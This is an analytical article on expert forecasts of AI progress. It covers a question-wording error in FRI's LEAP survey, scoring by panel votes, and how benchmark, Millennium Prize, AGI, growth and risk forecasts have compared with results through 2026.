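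A fuller analysis came in December from a pseudonymous writer, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. It distinguishes three questions that FRI's report had mixed up:

- How likely is rapid progress? The main text reported the results as answers to this question.
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? A footnote described the question this way.
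- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? This is what FRI had asked.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. She should then forecast that about 36% of the panel will choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). Anyone who reads the 36% as her probability of rapid progress will overestimate that probability by more than half.

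If the panel has only two options, "rapid" and "not rapid", she should give "rapid" a 23% chance of winning, the same as her own probability of rapid progress, because a mistaken minority changes the vote share but not the winner. Her answer to the economics survey's question is therefore closer to her own view in this case, although it wouldn't be if she expected most of the panel to be wrong.

Respondents may have mixed up the questions too. One participating superforecaster admitted misreading LEAP's question, and titotal thought others probably had too. The instructions probably made this worse. After asking about a future panel's votes, FRI told respondents to "select which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views", which sounds like a request for their own opinion. The economics survey repeated the instruction.

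FRI first agreed to explain that its figures were for the "best matching" scenario. By 2 December 2025, it had also corrected the report to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the rapid scenario is closest. It made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The report now describes the question accurately, but the correction doesn't show which question respondents thought they were answering.

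Ezra Karger, who co-wrote both surveys, told titotal that the issue had no large effect on the report's results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. That is a fair defence of the report as a whole, and titotal accepted it. But few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and this was the one readers were most likely to quote.

The economics survey began in October 2025, so its different wording wasn't a response to the criticism. Its summary has a milder version of the same problem. Karger and colleagues write that the average economist gives a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress, but the economists were forecasting what a panel would choose.

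### The results

The table gives the average answers.

| Group | Question | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Share of the panel's votes | 28% | About 49% | 23% |
| Economists | Probability of getting the most votes | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts in the economics survey | Probability of getting the most votes | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters in the economics survey | Probability of getting the most votes | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
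| General public in the economics survey | Probability of getting the most votes | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

LEAP's figure for moderate is 100% minus the other two figures. This works because averages of answers that add up to 100% also add up to 100%, which medians may not do. For example, the AI experts' median answers in the economics survey were 30% for slow, 50% for moderate and 15% for rapid, which add up to 95%.

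The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of the AI experts gave the slow scenario 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

The same beliefs can produce a lower figure for rapid progress in the economics survey than in LEAP's. Ben, for example, gave rapid progress a probability of 10% but expected it to get 22% of the votes. So the economists didn't necessarily expect slower progress than LEAP's experts, even though they gave rapid progress 14.0% rather than 23%.

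The different questions, though, can't easily explain the rest of the results. Asking which scenario will win usually raises the favourite's percentage, as it did with Ben, whose answer for moderate rose from 48% to 70%. But the economists' average for moderate was slightly lower than LEAP's, and their average for slow was about ten percentage points higher.

A later LEAP wave provides a better comparison. In February 2026, LEAP's panel answered a shortened version of the economics survey, including the scenario forecasts. These are the median answers from the two groups of economists:

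| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics survey | 39.9% | 50% | 10% |
| LEAP, February 2026 | 25% | 50% | 20% |

If the shortened version kept the original question, the question's wording can't explain why LEAP's economists gave rapid progress twice the probability that economists in the economics survey did. The two surveys recruited people differently, so they may have reached different kinds of economists. Timing could also have contributed. LEAP's wave ran from 9 February to 2 March, while many people had answered the economics survey months earlier, when AI was less capable.

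The median answers from all 231 LEAP experts in February were about 24%, 50% and 20%, fairly close to the average vote shares that the panel had forecast in 2025. This is only weak evidence that many respondents treat the two questions as the same, because the panel's membership had partly changed and eight months of AI progress could have offset the effect of the new wording.

### Showing respondents an earlier result

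The economics survey showed respondents a note about LEAP's preliminary results before they gave their own numbers. According to the note, the average expert had estimated that 29.8% of panelists would choose slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid.

It was reasonable to include the current experts' vote shares. Experts' current views are useful evidence about what a panel will think in 2030, and a careful forecaster would look them up. But the numbers could also have anchored people who had no firm opinion, and because they were vote shares, anyone who copied them would have been answering the wrong question.

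The economists clearly didn't all copy the note. Their averages for slow and rapid were each more than eight percentage points from LEAP's, though their average for moderate was within one point.

That doesn't rule out anchoring. Suppose the economists would have given rapid progress an average of 6% without the note, and seeing it moved them halfway towards 22.3%. They would have ended up at about 14%, which is what the survey found. But they might also have given 14% without the note. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would have had to show the note to only a random half of the respondents.

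### Scoring forecasts by a panel's votes

FRI wants to find out how accurate its forecasters are, so it needs an outcome to compare with their answers. Reasonable people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI can count the panel's votes and use the result as the outcome.

Each forecast is therefore scored against other people's opinions, an approach FRI calls intersubjective resolution. It relies on the wisdom of crowds, which means that a group's combined judgment tends to be better than that of most of its members.

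According to titotal, FRI scores the answers by squared error. If a forecaster predicts 22% and 30% of the panel chooses rapid, the penalty is 8², or 64. Under this rule, the best answer for an unsure forecaster is the average of the possible vote shares, weighted by their probabilities. For the expert who expected a vote share of either 90% or 20%, that average is 36%. If the penalty were simply the size of the error, she should answer 20%, because that is the more likely result.

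Respondents who don't know the rule might reasonably answer differently. In an example from the original critic, someone who thinks an Icelandic volcano has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 is asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted. The critic's answer was 100%, because an eruption is slightly more likely than not and the volcanologists would all agree about it. Under squared error, answering 100% has an expected penalty of 4,900, compared with about 2,500 for answering 51%. The best answer is therefore the probability itself, as it was for Carla, who also expected everyone to agree.

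Karger's main argument for asking panelists to predict the panel's answers is that someone whose own opinion is useless as a forecast might still predict accurately what colleagues will say, and FRI can reward that accuracy. Karger's example is Bob, a stubborn panelist who will say that progress is rapid whatever happens. Another commenter on the EA Forum noted that questions about other people can also produce franker answers. An AI company's employee, for example, might be reluctant to admit expecting slow progress but comfortable predicting that others will say so.

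Titotal objects that one number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. A forecaster who expects half the panel to choose the rapid scenario may think that rapid progress has a 50% chance and the panel will recognise it, or may think that panelists choose at random between two scenarios. A high score would show that a person is good at predicting the panel, which is evidence of skill at predicting AI only if the panel judges AI well.

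The panel's membership may also change. FRI's early results covered 339 experts, but only 231 were in the comparison from February 2026. If the people who leave are mostly sceptics, the share voting for "rapid" could rise without any change in AI. Panelists could also vote to make their own earlier forecasts look accurate, although one vote among 339 would move the result by only 0.3 percentage points.

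Rewards based on the 2030 vote can't be paid until then. Reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger helped develop, allows earlier payment by rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters say now. But it can discourage people from using private information. An engineer who has seen an impressive unreleased model would do best to ignore it, because the other forecasters don't know about it. If the reward depends on the 2030 vote, the engineer should use the information, since the panel will probably have seen the model by then.

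One advantage of vote shares over probabilities of winning is that scoring them would reward a forecaster who expected a close result. If the panel splits 40–38–22, for example, slow wins even though moderate almost tied with it.

titotal suggested asking people directly for their own probability of each scenario, then adding one or two questions that FRI could score: how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice, and how many panelists would recognise rapid progress if it happened. With Ben's probabilities and the votes he expects in each case, anyone can calculate his 22%. Nobody can work backwards from the 22% to his probabilities. The extra questions would make the survey longer, but they would tell readers what the experts believe as well as what they expect other experts to say.

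### Tasks, occupations and the effects of wording

The best evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which randomly assigned researchers to forecast when AI could do either every task or every occupation. The forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. Because the assignment was random, the two groups probably held similar beliefs, so the gap must come mostly from the wording.

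The word "occupation" may make people think of everything a surgeon's or priest's job involves, while "task" may suggest something small and self-contained.

A later analysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the answers to both versions and shows the range of the middle half of individual forecasts. This is better than reporting only the earlier date because it includes the effect of wording in the uncertainty. It doesn't show which version is closer to what the researchers believe.

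The result gives reason to worry about FRI's scenarios, which contain far more ambiguous wording, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. Two groups can disagree by decades about when an event will reach a 50% chance of having happened and still give similar, low probabilities for 2030.

The answers to a single version of the question can't settle the matter either. A commenter who had recommended a grant to FRI argued that most respondents evidently didn't find the slow scenario too ambitious, because they hadn't given it much weight. The critic replied that people could use almost any result to dismiss the problem. If 95% had chosen the slow scenario, for example, someone could have said that respondents had seen past the wording. Nobody would have discovered the 69-year gap if AI Impacts had asked only about tasks.

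An FRI author said that LEAP includes experiments on wording and that FRI would publish the results. A useful experiment would divide the 339 experts at random into three equal groups. One group would forecast the vote shares, another would give the probability that each scenario wins, and the third would give their own probability of each scenario. In February 2026, the middle half of LEAP's experts gave the rapid scenario between 10% and 30%. If the answers in the experiment varied about as much, a difference of roughly four percentage points between two groups' averages would be enough to show that the question had affected the answers.

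## What experts forecast and how the forecasts have fared

FRI can't score its scenario forecasts until the panel votes at the end of 2030. But its experts have also made narrower forecasts, and AI results are already available for four of them.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | Asked | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 75% by 2030 | 2025 | 40.7% at the end of 2025; probably above 75% now |
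| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hardest problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | November–December 2025 | 33% |
| METR's longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helps to | 60% chance by 2040 | August–September 2025 | Computer-checked proofs for two problems, but no prize |

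### FrontierMath

FrontierMath has a base set of problems, Tiers 1 to 3, and a much harder extension, Tier 4. The median expert in the survey by Murphy and colleagues expected AI to score 75% on the base set by 2030. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%.

AI has probably since passed 75% on Tiers 1 to 3, the problems the forecast covered, though this is an inference from a score on Tier 4. The technology news site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, and a model that solves nearly all of those harder problems is unlikely to fail a quarter of the easier ones.

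Corrections to the benchmark make the forecast harder to score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that corrected 123 problems in the base set and removed five, leaving 295. Eight months earlier, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. If errors had made a quarter of the original problems impossible to answer correctly, the highest possible score would have been 75%. Some of the errors were probably less serious, but the experts couldn't have known how far above their forecast the highest possible score was.

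The benchmark provides little information about reliability. By October 2025, AI models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once, but two months later no single model scored much above 40%. Cost is less of an obstacle. An attempt would cost at most $50 at a price of $50 per million tokens, because Epoch AI limits each attempt to a million tokens, while a typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

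### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, more than four years earlier than forecast.

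The miss is smaller than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out under FRI's article that the four leading models had each solved one problem at the time of the survey. Between them they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total.

Luck could explain some of the result. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time. But the forecast was for the best score by any model. If ten such models took the test independently, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of them solved five. A forecast of the record on a small test should therefore be higher than a forecast of a typical model's score.

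### METR's 80% time horizon

When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This passed the public's median forecast and nearly reached the experts' with more than seven months of the year left. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few respondents may have seen the result before answering.

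The experts hadn't assumed a slowdown in 2026. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, close to the rate METR measured between 2019 and 2025.

Their longer forecast is harder to understand. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If it stood at 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours around September 2027. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, which is much closer to that trend, and 2037 among the public. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. They may also have doubted that METR could keep measuring the horizon, which would be reasonable, since METR's tasks are already too easy for the best models.

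### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. The median answer for 2040 was 60%.

A year later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together and found a proof that a fluid can do this. The work took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version of the proof in Lean.

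The proof's status is still unsettled in two respects:

- The written argument and the Lean code don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found the discrepancy. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says that its model may have found two different proofs.
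- In OpenAI's solution, an outside force pushes the fluid. Clay's official wording allows this, but Scientific American notes that many experts imagine the problem without such a force, and some may regard the solution as a loophole.

Clay said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the review. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, claimed in November to have a solution without the outside force, but hadn't released a data file that others need to check it.

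The evidence is stronger for a second problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof he had developed with Claude. The next day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof and the formal statement of the hypothesis. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check that found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. Nobody yet fully understands the argument. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Clay hasn't decided whether to award the prize.

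Whether these results fulfil a forecast depends on how much of the work the forecast requires AI to do. Alpöge writes that he guided the project towards a promising approach before Claude "far outpaced" him. That easily counts as substantial assistance, but it wouldn't satisfy Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

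LEAP's experts were right to think that AI was more likely than not to help solve one of these problems by 2040, but few of them can have expected it so soon. If the chance of success were the same each year, a 60% chance by 2040 would imply a chance of about 7% by November 2026.

None of this shows that AI has reached parity with mathematicians, because one success settles the question at any cost and after any number of failures. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the Navier–Stokes effort cost several million dollars in computing. Three million dollars would cover a mathematician's salary of $150,000 a year for 20 years. The computing therefore cost far more than one person's salary for 88 hours, but probably less than universities have paid people to work on the problem since the 1930s. FRI's cost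 condition doesn't specify which comparison to use for a job that no human has finished.

### What the early misses show

AI has done better than the experts expected on most of these questions. In earlier research, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on the MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension) benchmarks.

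But forecasters don't always aim too low. Epoch AI compared its own respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |

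Forecasts by Epoch AI's respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The test itself may partly explain the forecast that was too high, because flawed problems probably limited even a perfect programmer to about 84% on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents expected fast progress in general, which may have helped their accuracy in a year when progress was fast.

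The misses by LEAP's experts also aren't independent. Someone who underestimates the overall pace of AI will tend to be wrong about both mathematics and programming, so several misses are weaker evidence than they seem.

An expert can underestimate AI's benchmark scores and still be right about real work. Suppose they predict that AI will score 50% on a programming benchmark and that clients would accept 60% of the solutions that pass, which implies that AI will complete 30% of similar jobs. AI actually scores 80%, but clients accept only 40% of the passing solutions, so it completes 32% of the jobs. The benchmark forecast was 30 points too low, but the job forecast was off by only 2. Such acceptance rates are plausible, since software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

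Experts may be too optimistic about how quickly AI spreads. The superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* expects self-driving cars to provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expects 7.3%. He assumes that the share will roughly double each year, and worries that an accident could lead to a regulatory backlash.

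The benchmark gains in mathematics, however, seem to have carried over to actual research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Mathematics is unusual because software can check many answers. The missed forecasts are therefore a good reason to expect faster progress on work that is easy to check, but a much weaker reason to expect it in writing novels, housework or customer service.

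The experts have changed their minds only slightly. FRI asked experts and superforecasters in 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Dates for general intelligence

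FRI's spring 2026 survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, and the system can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

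The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and leaving out that condition makes AGI sound closer than forecast. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 given that it does, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance would reach 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

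The definition limits cost but allows a system to cost more than a person. That allowance may not matter for long, because if the cost of a given ability falls fivefold a year, a system that costs five times as much as a person will match the person's cost a year later. The definition doesn't mention reliability, although a system that often failed would struggle to outperform 90% of professionals. A footnote to FRI's article omits cost and describes the milestone differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

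These answers are hard to reconcile with the scenario forecasts. In February 2026, the median LEAP expert gave the rapid scenario about a 20% chance for 2030. The AGI answers imply about the same chance by 2039, although AGI, unlike the rapid scenario, doesn't require robots. One explanation is that the rapid scenario only has to match reality better than the other two scenarios, whereas AI has to meet the AGI standard in every occupation.

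AI Impacts' definition of HLMI has a stricter cost condition than FRI's definition of AGI and also leaves out reliability. The 2023 AI Impacts survey put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had a year before. Both surveys used the same definition, so forecasters who rely on such dates should expect them to move again.

### Economic growth under rapid progress

The scenarios let researchers ask what would happen if AI became very capable, even when respondents doubt that it will. If progress is rapid, respondents to the economics survey expect that by 2050 the economy will grow 3.5% a year and 55% of adults will be in the labour force, meaning they have a job or are looking for one.

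That growth rate is modest for a world where AI can run whole companies. An economy growing 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. But the scenario describes what AI can do in 2030, and economists may expect regulation, slow adoption or shortages of other resources to limit its effect on growth for decades.

The economists disagreed more about the effects of capable AI than about whether it would arrive. Either kind of disagreement can produce different growth forecasts. Suppose everyone expects 2% growth without rapid AI progress. If two economists agree that rapid progress would raise growth to 3.5%, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 30%, their overall forecasts are 2.15% and 2.45%, a gap of 0.3 percentage points. If two others both give rapid progress a 20% chance, but one expects it to bring 2.5% growth and the other 8%, their forecasts are 2.1%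 and 3.2%, a gap of 1.1 points. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would narrow only the first gap.

LEAP's experts are more optimistic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The forecast for developing economies, which grew 4.4% in 2025, is close to 6%. Some respondents thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

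### Risks and benefits

LEAP's ninth and tenth waves, between May and July 2026, covered the wider effects of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the slow and rapid scenarios in much the same way as the original survey, and neither wave's article mentions a change to them. But such short descriptions wouldn't show a change to individual tasks.

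The table gives the median expert's forecasts. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years.

| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
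| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The differences between the columns aren't necessarily effects of AI. For 2026, the median expert expected cybercrime losses of $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress, but the state of AI in 2030 can't affect losses in 2026. Respondents probably assumed that if AI is very capable in 2030, it must already have been improving quickly in 2026. They may have made similar assumptions about wealth or politics when they forecast disease and life expectancy.

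Some forecasts from these waves may be settled sooner. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

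Experts expect much less change in life satisfaction. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 or 5.6. No group's median exceeded 6.1, even under rapid progress. Respondents pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely moved the average, and some expected the wealth from AI to be shared too unevenly to raise it.
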